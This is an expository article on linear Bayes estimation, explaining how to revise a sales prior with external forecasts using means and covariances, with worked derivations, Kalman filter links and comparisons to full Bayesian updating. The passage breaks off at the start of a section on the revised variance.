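# Linear Bayes estimation: revising a prior with external forecasts using only means and covariances

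## The problem and the two formulas

Linear Bayes estimation, which many statisticians call Bayes linear statistics, is a method for revising an expectation when new information arrives. It starts with an expected value and a variance for each uncertain quantity and a covariance for each pair, and revises these, whereas a standard Bayesian analysis starts with a full probability distribution over everything uncertain and revises that. The method suits forecasting because often someone already has a view of what will happen and then receives a forecast from outside.

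Suppose a planner at a manufacturer expects to sell 100 units of a product next month, and a consultant hired to study the market forecasts 110. Most people would settle on a number in between, since ignoring the forecast seems wasteful and adopting it outright seems credulous. But the planner has no reason to prefer the midpoint to any other compromise without judging how closely the consultant's forecasts follow actual sales. The planner also needs to know how wrong the new number could be, because the amount of spare stock to hold depends on it. The problem is to work out how far the expectation should move and how much uncertainty should remain.

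### What the planner states in advance

The outcome, $r$, is next month's sales. Its expectation, $E(r)$, or mean, is usually defined as the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Linear Bayes methods use another definition, proposed by the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, that doesn't require probabilities. *Posterior Belief Assessment* (2015) defines a person's expectation of a quantity $X$ as the number $c$ that the person would choose when facing a penalty of $(X-c)^2$. Because the penalty squares the miss, a miss of 20 units is penalized four times as much as a miss of 10. A planner who would choose 100 under that rule has an expectation of 100, whether or not the planner could say how probable sales of 87 are.

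The variance, $\text{Var}(r)$, is the squared miss that the planner expects from that choice. If the variance is 100, its square root, the standard deviation, is 10, and a miss of about ten units would not be surprising. Wooff (1998), in *Adjusting beliefs by data*, describes expectations as educated guesses and variances as the accuracy of those guesses, which is a good way to read both terms from here on.

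The covariance of two quantities $r$ and $g$ is the expected product of their deviations from their expectations, $E[(r-E(r))(g-E(g))]$. It is positive when the two tend to fall on the same side of their expectations. *Bayes linear covariance matrix adjustment* (Wilkinson, 1995) gives the example of rain on Saturday and rain on Sunday, where knowing the first helps a lot in predicting the second. Because the size of a covariance depends on the units, people often divide it by the two standard deviations to get the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Both measure only linear association, so a value of zero does not rule out a nonlinear relationship. The covariance matrix of a list of quantities holds their variances on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair in the other cells.

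The prior is what the decision maker, here the planner, believes before seeing the forecast. In linear Bayes work it consists only of means, variances and covariances, rather than the probability distribution used in ordinary Bayesian work.

The prior means and covariances have to cover the forecast as well as the sales. Until the planner opens the consultant's report, the planner does not know whether the forecast, $g$, is 95, 110 or 130, so $g$ is an uncertain quantity with an expectation, a variance and a covariance with sales. Once the report is open, $g$ is an observation, like a thermometer reading. The planner does not need to trust the consultant or know the consultant's method, only to judge whether high forecasts tend to go with high sales, and how strongly.

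$\text{Var}(g)$ is the planner's uncertainty, before seeing the forecast, about which number the consultant will report. It is easily confused with the margin of error that the consultant prints next to the forecast. A consultant who reports 100 every month, whatever the market is doing, has a forecast variance of zero even though the forecasts are useless.

### One outcome and one forecast

The revised expectation is

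$$E_g(r) = E(r) + \frac{\text{Cov}(r,g)}{\text{Var}(g)}\,\bigl(g - E(g)\bigr)$$

and the revised variance is

$$\text{Var}_g(r) = \text{Var}(r) - \frac{\text{Cov}(r,g)^2}{\text{Var}(g)}.$$

In the first formula, $g-E(g)$ is the surprise: the gap between what the consultant reported and what the planner thought the consultant would report. The fraction in front of it is the weight, the number of units by which expected sales should rise for each unit of surprise. Covariance in the numerator makes the weight larger when forecasts and sales move together. Variance in the denominator makes it smaller when forecasts jump about a lot. The second formula starts from the planner's original variance and takes away the part that the forecast accounts for. Among all rules that consist of a constant plus a multiple of $g$, this one has the smallest expected squared error, and the revised variance is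 the size of that error. (The proof is short and comes in the next section.)

Suppose the planner's prior gives sales a mean of 100 and a variance of 100, and gives the consultant's forecast a mean of 100 and a variance of 125, with a covariance of 100 between the two. The planner could arrive at these figures, for example, by thinking that the forecast will equal true sales plus an uncorrelated error with mean zero and variance 25. The forecast turns out to be 110, so the surprise is 10. The weight is 100/125, or 0.8, so expected sales rise by 8 to 108. The variance falls from 100 to 100 − 100²/125 = 20, which reduces the standard deviation from 10 units to about 4.5.

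If the planner thinks this consultant tends to flatter clients, and so expects a forecast of 105 rather than 100, a report of 110 is a surprise of only 5 and the revised mean is 104. The formula thus already corrects for a known bias. If the expected forecast stays at 100 but the covariance is 50, the weight falls to 0.4 and the revised mean is again 104, but the revised variance is 80. Halving the covariance halves the weight and cuts the reduction in variance to a quarter, from 80 to 20. A mediocre forecast can therefore shift the planner's best guess noticeably while leaving most of the uncertainty.

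The inputs also constrain each other. With a covariance of 100 and a forecast variance of 125, the planner's variance for sales must be at least 80. If the planner set it at 60, the revised variance would be −20, but a variance can't be negative. The error would be in the planner's stated beliefs, because no two quantities can have those variances and that covariance.

The second formula does not include the observed forecast. Had the consultant reported 90, the revised mean would be 92 and the revised variance would still be 20. The planner can therefore work out how much uncertainty the report will remove before paying for it, and Wooff treats such advance assessment as part of the learning process. But the variance would also stay at 20 if the consultant reported 300, almost eighteen standard deviations from what the planner expected. Any sensible planner would suspect a typing error or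 a bad prior, yet the formulas would return a revised mean of 260 with the same variance of 20. Wooff therefore adds a second step, comparing the data with what the prior led the planner to expect. *Bayes linear variance adjustment for time series* gives an example from competitive retail markets. The data pushed one estimate well outside the range the prior had allowed, and the paper treats the jump as a warning about the prior specification.

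### Several outcomes and several forecasts

A real planner has many products and perhaps more than one consultant. Let $r$ now be a vector of $n$ outcomes and $g$ a vector of $m$ forecasts. The formulas keep their form, with matrices in place of single numbers:

$$E_g(r) = E(r) + \text{Cov}(r,g)\,\text{Var}(g)^{-1}\,\bigl(g - E(g)\bigr)$$

$$\text{Var}_g(r) = \text{Var}(r) - \text{Cov}(r,g)\,\text{Var}(g)^{-1}\,\text{Cov}(g,r)$$

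The first formula is easiest to read from right to left. $g-E(g)$ is the list of $m$ surprises. Multiplying by $\text{Var}(g)^{-1}$, the inverse of the forecasts' covariance matrix, replaces the earlier division by $\text{Var}(g)$ and also accounts for forecasts that partly repeat each other. Multiplying by $\text{Cov}(r,g)$, a table with one row per outcome and one column per forecast, then turns the result into a shift for each outcome. In the second formula, $\text{Cov}(g,r)$ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and the product after the minus sign is the variance that the forecasts remove.

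Cumming and Vernon (2010), in *Introduction to Bayes Linear Statistics*, give a small example with two unknowns and two observable quantities, which can just as well stand for two outcomes and two forecasts. All four have mean 0 and variance 100. The first outcome correlates 0.52 with the first forecast and 0.61 with the second. The second outcome correlates 0.32 with the first forecast and 0.98 with the second. The forecasts correlate 0.28 with each other. Working through the matrices gives

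$$E_g(r_1) = 0.381\,g_1 + 0.507\,g_2, \qquad E_g(r_2) = 0.051\,g_1 + 0.961\,g_2.$$

On its own, the first forecast would have a weight of 0.52 for the first outcome. When the second forecast is also used, that weight falls to 0.381, because the second already contains some of the same information. Cumming and Vernon then suppose that the observed values are −8 and 10, which gives revised means of 2.02 and 9.20. Both means rise, even though one forecast was well below its expected value, because the other has more weight for both outcomes. The revised variances are 49.06 and 4.64, so the forecasts remove about half of the uncertainty about the first outcome and 95 per cent of it for the second. Cumming and Vernon call this share the resolution. The covariance between the outcomes also changes, from 55.71 to −5.83, and the correlation from 0.56 to about −0.39. This means that if the first outcome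 is above its revised mean, the second is more likely to be below its own.

$\text{Var}(g)$ has no inverse when one forecast is an exact combination of others, for instance when a consultant sends figures for two regions and also their sum. The usual remedy is to use a generalised inverse instead. Astfalck, Bird and Williamson (2024), in *Generalised Bayes Linear Inference*, write both formulas with a generalised inverse from the start.

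Notation varies between authors. The Bayes linear literature calls $E_g(r)$ the adjusted expectation and $\text{Var}_g(r)$ the adjusted variance. Some forecasting papers write the adjusted expectation as $E(r|g)$, which in most of statistics means the conditional expectation, the mean of $r$ given $g$ under a full joint distribution. The adjusted and conditional expectations are not always equal.

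### How much there is to specify

For one outcome and one forecast, the planner supplies five numbers. In general, $k = n + m$ quantities require $k$ means, $k$ variances and $k(k-1)/2$ covariances, or $k(k+3)/2$ numbers in all. Ten products with one forecast each require 230 numbers. Computing only the revised means requires fewer, because $\text{Var}(r)$ appears only in the second formula.

A full joint distribution requires far more. If the planner sorts each of those twenty quantities into just ten bands, there are $10^{20}$ combinations, and each needs a probability. In practice nobody specifies all of these, and people instead choose a family of distributions with a manageable number of parameters. But a distribution fixes infinitely many moments (the mean, the variance and higher-order moments), and Cumming and Vernon doubt that anyone believes everything this implies. They suspect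 that the popular families are popular partly because their algebra is easy.

The main advantage of using only means and covariances is that the planner assumes less. A multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve for several quantities at once, also has exactly $k(k+3)/2$ parameters, so a planner who assumed one would write down the same 230 numbers. But that planner would also be asserting that sales are as likely to beat expectations by 30 units as to fall short by 30, and would be putting a definite probability on a collapse in demand. A planner who specifies only means and covariances asserts neither, but gets no such probabilities in the answer.

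230 numbers is also a lot to ask for. In *Hierarchies Everywhere*, Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping (2022) find that estimating $\text{Var}(g)$ and $\text{Cov}(r,g)$ is fairly simple for a few series but "daunting" for large collections, and they spend much of the paper on ways to build both from fewer inputs.

### Where the method comes from

The philosophical root is de Finetti's *Theory of Probability*, published in English in two volumes in 1974 and 1975. De Finetti took expectation, which he called prevision, as the basic notion and defined the probability of an event as the expectation of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A person may then state a few expectations without specifying a full probability distribution. Wilkinson points out that the penalty de Finetti used to define expectations works only if the person minds a loss of 100 exactly a hundred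 times as much as a loss of 1, which is seldom true of money. He prefers penalties in raffle tickets for a single prize, where each ticket adds the same amount to the chance of winning.

The technique is older than those English volumes. Wilkinson traces several of the key results to Mervyn Stone in 1963 and John Hartigan in 1969. Michael Goldstein of Durham University joined the technique to the philosophy. In a 1981 paper on revising previsions, he argued that revising expectations could serve as a foundation for statistical inference. Wilkinson takes the paper's central claim to be that the linear rule generalises Bayes' theorem rather than merely approximating it. Further papers followed through the 1980s, and David Wooff wrote a programming language, B/D, to carry out the calculations. The standard account is Goldstein and Wooff's *Bayes Linear Statistics* (2007). More recently, Astfalck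 and colleagues extended the method to quantities that must obey restrictions, such as counts, which cannot be negative.

Hollyman and colleagues applied the method, which they call Linear Bayes Estimation, to external forecasts of many related time series. They predict every series with a baseline model, then revise those predictions with forecasts from another source. They recommend the approach when a full prior for every part of a model is impractical. They note that Richard Grinold and Ronald Kahn had already based forecast refinement in portfolio management on it in 1999, and that the same formulas arise in the literature on expert opinion. Their paper misprints the formula for the revised variance, with a plus sign where the minus sign should be. With the plus sign, the consultant's report would have raised the planner's variance from 100 to 180.

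## Deriving the revised mean and variance

Both formulas come from finding the estimate with the smallest expected squared error among all estimates that are linear in the forecasts. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra and does not require specifying a probability distribution.

Suppose the planner now manages two products, kettles and toasters. The planner expects to sell 100 kettles and 80 toasters, with variances of 100 and 64. The covariance is 40, which is positive because a good month for one tends to be a good month for the other. The consultant forecasts only kettles. As in the earlier example, the forecast is true kettle sales plus noise with a variance of 25, so it has a mean of 100, a variance of 125 and a covariance of 100 with kettle sales. The noise is also uncorrelated with toaster sales, so the forecast's covariance with toaster sales is 40. The consultant again reports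 110.

### Minimising the expected squared error

We start with kettles alone and consider every estimate of the form $h + Hg$, where $h$ is a constant and $H$ is the weight on the forecast $g$. Setting $h = 100$ and $H = 0$ ignores the consultant, $h = 0$ and $H = 1$ adopts the forecast, and $h = 50$ and $H = 0.5$ takes the midpoint between 100 and the forecast.

Adding and subtracting the expectations splits the error of any candidate into three pieces:

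$$r - h - Hg = \bigl(r - E(r)\bigr) - H\bigl(g - E(g)\bigr) + b, \qquad b = E(r) - h - H\,E(g).$$

The first two pieces have expectation zero and $b$ is a fixed number, so squaring and taking expectations gives

$$E\bigl[(r-h-Hg)^2\bigr] = \text{Var}(r) - 2H\,\text{Cov}(r,g) + H^2\,\text{Var}(g) + b^2.$$

The constant $h$ appears only in $b^2$, which can't be negative, so the best $h$ makes $b$ zero. This gives $h = E(r) - H\,E(g)$, so a forecast that matches the planner's expectation should leave the prior mean unchanged. The remaining terms form a quadratic in $H$ with slope $-2\,\text{Cov}(r,g) + 2H\,\text{Var}(g)$. The slope is zero at $H = \text{Cov}(r,g)/\text{Var}(g)$, and substituting this $H$ and $h$ into $h + Hg$ gives the formula for the revised mean.

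For kettles the quadratic is $100 - 200H + 125H^2 = 20 + 125(H - 0.8)^2$, so the best weight is 0.8, which leaves an expected squared error of 20. Ignoring the consultant ($H = 0$) leaves 100. The consultant is accurate enough that adopting the forecast outright ($H = 1$) leaves 25, less than the 31.25 left by the midpoint ($H = 0.5$).

With several outcomes, $h$ is a vector, $H$ is a matrix with one row per outcome and one column per forecast, and the squared error becomes an error matrix, $M = E[(r-h-Hg)(r-h-Hg)^\top]$, where $\top$ swaps rows and columns. Its diagonal holds the expected squared error for each outcome. Write $H^* = \text{Cov}(r,g)\,\text{Var}(g)^{-1}$ for the proposed weights. The same expansion, followed by completing the square, gives

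$$M = \Bigl[\text{Var}(r) - \text{Cov}(r,g)\,\text{Var}(g)^{-1}\,\text{Cov}(g,r)\Bigr] + (H-H^*)\,\text{Var}(g)\,(H-H^*)^\top + b\,b^\top.$$

(Multiplying out the middle term and using $H^*\,\text{Var}(g) = \text{Cov}(r,g)$ confirms it.) The bracket is the revised variance, and it does not depend on the planner's choice of $h$ and $H$. The other two terms are matrix versions of squares, so they can only add to the error, and both vanish when $H = H^*$ and $b = 0$.

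Mukasa (2025), in *Bayes linear estimator in the general linear model*, completes the square in the same way for regression coefficients and compares matrices using the Löwner order. In that order, $M$ is at least as large as $M^*$ if every weighted combination of the outcomes has an expected squared error at least as large under $M$ as under $M^*$. So the same $H^*$ is best for kettles, toasters, their total and revenue at any prices, and the planner doesn't have to decide which matters most.

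The revised mean is "best" only among linear estimates, and *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) points out that a nonlinear estimate may do better when the noise is not normally distributed. It is also best only on average over the planner's prior, and need not have the smallest error for each possible level of sales. If true kettle sales are 120, for example, the consultant's forecasts will average 120 but the revised means will average only 116, because the formula moves every forecast a fifth of the way back towards 100. Mukasa shows that this kind of bias is present for any finite prior variance. The adjustment reduces the mean squared error if true sales are within 15 units of 100 and increases it if they are further away. A planner whose prior standard deviation is 10 should accept that trade, but a planner who has badly misjudged the prior will get worse estimates.

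Someone who distrusts priors can't easily avoid them by choosing a linear compromise directly. Mukasa cites Rao's 1976 result that if no other linear rule beats a given one in every case, the given rule is the linear Bayes estimate for some prior, or a limit of such estimates. A planner who takes the midpoint behaves as if the prior variance for kettles were 25, and one who adopts the forecast outright behaves as if it were unlimited.

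### The product that nobody forecast

The two weights in $H^*$ are 100/125 = 0.8 for kettles and 40/125 = 0.32 for toasters. The forecast is 10 above its expected value, so expected sales rise to 108 kettles and 83.2 toasters. The revised covariance matrix is

$$\text{Var}_g(r) = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 40\\ 40 & 64\end{pmatrix} - \frac{1}{125}\begin{pmatrix}100\\ 40\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}100 & 40\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}20 & 8\\ 8 & 51.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

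Expected toaster sales rose by 3.2, although the consultant wrote nothing about toasters. The rise comes entirely from the planner's own covariance of 40. Before the report, the planner believed that each extra kettle sold goes with 40/100 = 0.4 extra toasters, so when expected kettle sales rose by 8, expected toaster sales rose by 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. Expected toaster sales would have stayed at 80 with a covariance of zero and fallen to 76.8 with a covariance of −40. An error in the planner's covariance therefore carries directly into the toaster estimate, even if the consultant is right about kettles.

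The kettle forecast also lowers the correlation between the two products from 0.5 to 0.25, because it removes much of their shared uncertainty. The planner will therefore learn less about toasters from any further news about kettles.

### The estimate as a projection

The algebra can be pictured geometrically by treating each uncertain quantity, minus its mean, as an arrow whose squared length is the variance. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is their correlation, so uncorrelated quantities are at right angles. The multiples of a single forecast form a line, and the combinations of two forecasts normally form a plane. A linear estimate has to lie on that line or plane, and the closest it can get to the tip of the outcome's arrow is the point directly below the tip, called the orthogonal projection.

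The right angle is enough to produce the formulas without any calculus. Astfalck, in *Some Recent and Rediscovered Developments in Bayes Linear Statistics*, derives them this way. The leftover error must have mean zero, which fixes $h$, and must be uncorrelated with the forecasts:

$$\text{Cov}(r - h - Hg,\; g) = \text{Cov}(r,g) - H\,\text{Var}(g) = 0.$$

Solving for $H$ gives $H^*$ again. (Astfalck's slides then print the surprise backwards, as $E(g) - g$. With that slip, a forecast of 110 would lower expected kettle sales to 92.)

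Klebanov, Sprungk and Sullivan (2020), in *The Linear Conditional Expectation in Hilbert Space*, prove the general version, in which the leftover error is uncorrelated with every linear function of the forecasts. A planner can therefore check the weights by plotting past errors against past forecasts. If the plot shows a slope, the weights were wrong, and changing them would have reduced the errors. The errors might still follow a curve when there is no slope, but no linear correction is left to make.

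In the example, kettle sales have a correlation of 0.894 with the forecast, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. For toasters, the correlation is 0.447 and the angle is about 63 degrees. Because the angle is larger for toasters, the forecast removes only 20 per cent of the variance in their sales, compared with 80 per cent for kettles.

The picture also explains the minus sign in the variance formula. The outcome's arrow is the long side of a right-angled triangle, with the estimate and the leftover error as the other two sides, so by Pythagoras

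$$\text{Var}(r) = \text{Var}\bigl(E_g(r)\bigr) + \text{Var}_g(r).$$

The variance of the estimate is $H^*\,\text{Var}(g)\,H^{*\top}$, which simplifies to $\text{Cov}(r,g)\,\text{Var}(g)^{-1}\,\text{Cov}(g,r)$. Cumming and Vernon call this the resolved variance. Subtracting it from the prior variance gives the revised variance. For kettles, the prior variance is 100 and the resolved variance is 80, so the revised variance is 20.

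Hollyman and colleagues print the plus sign in all four places where they state the variance formula, but it can't be right. One candidate estimate ignores the forecast and leaves a variance of 100 for kettles, so the best candidate can't leave 180. Their formula for the mean is correct. But their algorithm also draws simulated outcomes from a normal distribution with the revised variance, so programming it as printed would give kettle draws with the correct mean but three times the correct standard deviation.

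### Adding precisions

The planner described the kettle forecast as true sales plus noise. In general, forecasts of this kind satisfy

$$g = Ar + e,$$

where $e$ is noise with mean zero, uncorrelated with $r$, and the matrix $A$ records which outcomes each forecast is about. For the kettle forecast, $A$ is the single row $(1\;\;0)$. It follows that $\text{Cov}(r,g) = \text{Var}(r)A^\top$ and $\text{Var}(g) = A\,\text{Var}(r)A^\top + \text{Var}(e)$, so the planner only has to specify the noise variance, and the prior supplies the rest.

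Under this model the formulas have a second form that uses precision, the inverse of variance. For kettles alone, the prior has a precision of 1/100 and the forecast has a precision of 1/25. These add up to 1/20, which gives the revised variance of 20. The revised mean is the average of 100 and 110 weighted by precision, and since the forecast is four times as precise as the prior, it gets four-fifths of the weight. In matrix terms,

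$$\text{Var}_g(r)^{-1} = \text{Var}(r)^{-1} + A^\top\text{Var}(e)^{-1}A,$$

$$E_g(r) = \text{Var}_g(r)\Bigl[\text{Var}(r)^{-1}E(r) + A^\top\text{Var}(e)^{-1}g\Bigr].$$

To prove that the two forms agree, let $S$ be the inverse of $\text{Var}(r)^{-1} + A^\top\text{Var}(e)^{-1}A$. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

$$S^{-1}\,\text{Var}(r)A^\top = A^\top\text{Var}(e)^{-1}\bigl[A\,\text{Var}(r)A^\top + \text{Var}(e)\bigr],$$

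and rearranging this gives $H^* = S A^\top\text{Var}(e)^{-1}$. The original variance formula is $(I - H^*A)\,\text{Var}(r)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Substituting for $H^*$ turns it into $S\bigl(S^{-1} - A^\top\text{Var}(e)^{-1}A\bigr)\text{Var}(r)$. The middle bracket is just $\text{Var}(r)^{-1}$, so the whole expression equals $S$. The same substitution in $(I - H^*A)E(r) + H^*g$ gives the mean.

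For the two products, the kettle forecast adds 1/25 = 0.04 to one cell of the precision matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.0133 & -0.0083\\ -0.0083 & 0.0208\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0.0533 & -0.0083\\ -0.0083 & 0.0208\end{pmatrix}.$$

Inverting the matrix on the right gives variances of 20 and 51.2 and a covariance of 8, as before. The toaster cell of the precision matrix did not change, but the toaster variance still fell because each variance depends on every cell of the precision matrix.

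Chiani, Petris and Win (2026), in *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter*, reach the precision form by treating the prior mean as one more noisy measurement of the outcomes. They then apply generalised least squares, which weights measurements by their precision, to the enlarged set. For kettles this means choosing the $x$ that minimises

$$\frac{(x-100)^2}{100} + \frac{(110-x)^2}{25}.$$

The sum is 4 at the prior mean and 1 at the forecast, and it reaches its minimum of 0.8 at $x = 108$. These calculations also require only means and covariances.

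The easier form to compute depends on whether there are more forecasts or more outcomes. The original form inverts a matrix with one row per forecast. The precision form inverts matrices with one row per outcome and also the noise matrix, which is trivial to invert if the forecasters' errors are uncorrelated. In that case, with fifty forecasters and two products, the precision form replaces a 50 × 50 inversion with 2 × 2 ones. With one forecast and a thousand products, the original form needs only a single division for its inversion, while the precision form has to invert 1000 × 1000 matrices.

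As Mukasa notes, the precision form requires the prior covariance matrix to have an inverse, and it has none if the outcomes include a total as well as all its parts. The precision form also fails for a forecast with no noise, whose precision would be infinite. The original form handles both cases, but the precision form makes it easy to represent having no prior information. The planner sets the prior precision to zero, and the answer becomes the generalised least-squares estimate from the forecasts alone, provided they cover every outcome.

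### Redundant and rescaled forecasts

Suppose the consultant's kettle forecast reaches the planner twice, once by email and once in a slide deck. The two copies have the same variance of 125 and a covariance of 125 with each other, so $\text{Var}(g)$ has no inverse. The derivation still works up to the equation $H\,\text{Var}(g) = \text{Cov}(r,g)$, which now has many solutions instead of one. For kettles, any two weights that add up to 0.8 will do. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, the usual choice of generalised inverse, picks the solution with the smallest weights:

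$$\text{Var}(g)^{\dagger} = \frac{1}{500}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = (0.4\;\;\;0.4).$$

Each copy of the forecast is 10 above expectation and raises the mean by 4, so the revised mean is 100 + 4 + 4 = 108. The variance is again 20, so sending the forecast twice has the same effect as sending it once.

Klebanov and colleagues show that with finitely many forecasts the equation always has a solution, because a combination of forecasts with zero variance, such as the difference between the two copies, can't covary with anything. Astfalck and colleagues allow any pseudo-inverse, since the choice among solutions doesn't matter as long as the data are consistent with the redundancy. If the email gives 110 and the slide deck 112, the planner has observed something that the prior ruled out. Relying on the email then gives a revised mean of 108, relying on the slides gives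 109.6, and the Moore–Penrose inverse gives 108.8. None of these is the right answer, because the prior wrongly treated the two forecasts as copies.

Nearly identical forecasts cause more trouble than identical ones when the planner estimates covariances from data. If the two forecasts have a covariance of 124.9 instead of 125, and each has a covariance of 100 with kettle sales, the weights are still about 0.4 each. But if one of the covariances with kettle sales is estimated at 101, the weights become −4.6 and 5.4, and a one-unit disagreement between the forecasts moves the revised mean by about five units. Klebanov and colleagues describe the standard remedy of adding a small constant to each diagonal entry of $\text{Var}(g)$ before inverting it. They prove that this minimises the expected squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Adding 5 here brings the weights back to about 0.30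 and 0.49.

Changing the units of the forecasts has no effect on the result. If $B$ is any invertible matrix and the forecasters send $Bg$ instead of $g$, the revision becomes

$$\text{Cov}(r,g)B^\top\bigl(B\,\text{Var}(g)B^\top\bigr)^{-1}B\bigl(g - E(g)\bigr) = \text{Cov}(r,g)\,\text{Var}(g)^{-1}\bigl(g - E(g)\bigr),$$

because every $B$ cancels. If the consultant counts kettles in dozens, the surprise shrinks from 10 to 0.83, but the weight grows from 0.8 to 9.6 and expected sales still rise by 8. The same goes for a consultant who habitually doubles every departure from 100 and so reports 120 instead of 110. As long as the planner knows about the habit, the report is worth exactly as much as before. What counts is the information in the forecasts, and the scale on which they arrive is irrelevant. The remedy for near-copies lacks this property, since adding 5 to a variance means something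 different in dozens than in single units.

### A second forecast, in sequence or all at once

A week later another consultant forecasts sales of 76 toasters. The planner thinks the noise in this forecast has a variance of 36 and is uncorrelated with sales and with the noise in the kettle consultant's forecast.

One way to use the toaster forecast is to treat the current beliefs as a new prior and apply the formulas again. After the kettle report the planner expected 83.2 toasters, so the surprise is −7.2. A week earlier it would have been −4. The variance of the toaster forecast is now 51.2 + 36 = 87.2. The weights are 8/87.2 = 0.092 for kettles and 51.2/87.2 = 0.587 for toasters.

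| | Mean, kettles | Mean, toasters | Variance, kettles | Variance, toasters | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 100 | 80 | 100 | 64 | 40 |
| After the kettle forecast | 108 | 83.2 | 20 | 51.2 | 8 |
| After both forecasts | 107.34 | 78.97 | 19.27 | 21.14 | 3.30 |

The other way is to go back to the original prior and use both forecasts together. Their variances are then 125 and 100, with a covariance of 40, and the surprises are 10 and −4:

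$$H^* = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 40\\ 40 & 64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}125 & 40\\ 40 & 100\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.771 & 0.092\\ 0.132 & 0.587\end{pmatrix}.$$

The revised mean is 100 + 7.71 − 0.37 = 107.34 for kettles and 80 + 1.32 − 2.35 = 78.97 for toasters, as in the table. Using the toaster forecast first gives the same results.

Cumming and Vernon explain why. The planner can split the toaster forecast into the part that the kettle forecast already predicted and a remainder. The remainder is uncorrelated with the kettle forecast, which puts the two at right angles, so the projections onto them add up. Wooff (1998), in *Partial adjustment of beliefs*, describes this step as removing the variability that the two sets of data have in common. If the planner skips it and adds together the adjustments that each forecast would make to the original prior on its own, the result is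 106.4 kettles and 80.64 toasters, and both figures are wrong.

The order of the forecasts doesn't affect the final beliefs, but it does affect how much each forecast appears to contribute. The kettle forecast removes 12.8 of the variance for toasters if it comes first but only 1.9 if it comes second, because the toaster forecast has already supplied most of the same information.

Engineers have used this kind of sequential revision since the 1960s in the Kalman filter, which tracks a moving object from noisy readings. The filter repeatedly predicts where the object will be next, with a covariance matrix for the prediction, and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. The correction is the linear Bayes formula, with the prediction as the prior and the measurement as the forecast. Engineers call $H^*$ the Kalman gain, and they call the surprise the innovation.

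Chiani and colleagues give the example of a robot moving in a straight line at about 4 metres per second, with a sensor that measures its position every half second but not its speed. The filter predicts a position of 2 metres at the first reading, and the sensor measures 1.8 metres. With their variances, the gain is 0.97 for position and 0.38 for speed, so the revised position is 1.81 metres and the revised speed is 3.92 metres per second. As with expected toaster sales, the expected speed changes because it is correlated in the prediction with the quantity that the sensor measures.

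They also show that when the measurement errors are uncorrelated with one another, the filter can process the measurements one at a time, dividing by a number instead of inverting a matrix, as the planner did with 87.2. If the two consultants' errors were correlated, the kettle forecast would also be evidence about the toaster consultant's error. The planner would then have to revise beliefs about that error before using the toaster forecast, or process the two forecasts together, as Chiani and colleagues recommend for groups of correlated sensors.

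## When the formulas can replace a full Bayesian update

Once the forecasts arrive, a full Bayesian analysis produces a new probability distribution for the outcomes, with a mean $E(r|g)$ and a variance $\text{Var}(r|g)$. People who use the linear formulas instead may be relying on any of three claims:

- the revised mean equals the conditional mean
- the revised variance equals the conditional variance
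- the revision is reasonable even if nobody has specified a joint distribution.

Each claim needs its own conditions, and published proofs sometimes establish the claim about the mean and then assert the one about the variance.

### When the revised mean is exact

The revised mean equals the conditional mean whenever the conditional mean is a linear function of the forecasts. To see why, suppose that $E(r|g) = a + Bg$ for some constant vector $a$ and matrix $B$. Averaging over all the forecasts that might arrive gives $E(r) = a + B\,E(g)$. The gap between $r$ and its conditional mean is uncorrelated with every function of $g$, so

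$$\text{Cov}(r,g) = \text{Cov}(a+Bg,\;g) = B\,\text{Var}(g).$$

Therefore $B = \text{Cov}(r,g)\,\text{Var}(g)^{-1}$, which is the weight matrix $H^*$, and the revised mean is $a + Bg$. Astfalck and colleagues give a similar proof, extending one Ericson published in 1969.

The best-known case is when $r$ and $g$ are jointly normal. The leftover $r - H^*g$ is always uncorrelated with $g$, and for jointly normal quantities zero correlation implies independence. The leftover's mean and variance therefore don't depend on the forecast's value, so both formulas are exact. The planner who expected 100 kettle sales and received a forecast of 110 would then have a normal distribution for sales with mean 108 and variance 20.

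The conditional mean is also linear in many cases that are far from normal. Suppose the planner wants to know $\theta$, the share of all shops that would stock a new kettle, and rings $n$ shops, of which $y$ say yes. The count $y$ plays the part of the forecast. If the prior for $\theta$ is a beta distribution, a common family for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters $a$ and $b$, then

$$E(\theta|y) = \frac{a+y}{a+b+n} = \frac{a+b}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b} + \frac{n}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{y}{n}.$$

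This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the share of shops that said yes. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives this result and a similar one for Poisson counts with a gamma prior, and calls the property they share "linear Bayes".

The beta and gamma priors here are conjugate, so Bayes' theorem turns each into another member of the same family. *General dependence structures for some models based on exponential families* (2021) states that the standard conjugate prior for an exponential family makes the posterior expectation of the data's mean linear in the sample mean. Exponential families include the normal, binomial, Poisson and gamma distributions. Astfalck and colleagues trace this result to a 1979 paper by Diaconis and Ylvisaker, but their summary leaves out that it applies to the mean of the data and not to every parameter. With $a = b = 2$ and four shops, for example, the posterior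 mean of $\theta$ rises by 0.125 with each extra yes. The posterior mean of the log-odds, $\log[\theta/(1-\theta)]$, rises from −1.28 to −0.58 to 0 with the first two yeses, in unequal steps of 0.70 and 0.58. The linear formula therefore gives only an approximation to a planner who works in log-odds.

When a forecast equals the outcome plus independent normal noise, the best estimate is linear only if the prior is also normal, as Barnes, Dytso and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multivariate Priors and the Linearity of Optimal Bayesian Estimators under Gaussian Noise*. So if the planner thinks kettle sales have a long upper tail and the consultant's errors are normal, the formulas can't give the exact revised mean.

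The formula is always exact when the forecast is a category. Suppose the consultant reports only that next month will be weak, normal or strong. The planner can code the report as three quantities, one for each grade, setting the reported grade's quantity to 1 and the others to 0. Any function of the grade is a linear combination of these three quantities, so the best linear estimate is also the best estimate of any kind. The three quantities always add up to 1, so $\text{Var}(g)$ needs a generalised inverse. In *Temporal coherence*, Goldstein treats ordinary Bayesian conditioning as this special case of the linear method.

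### The revised variance is an average

The prior variance splits into the average conditional variance and the variance of the conditional mean:

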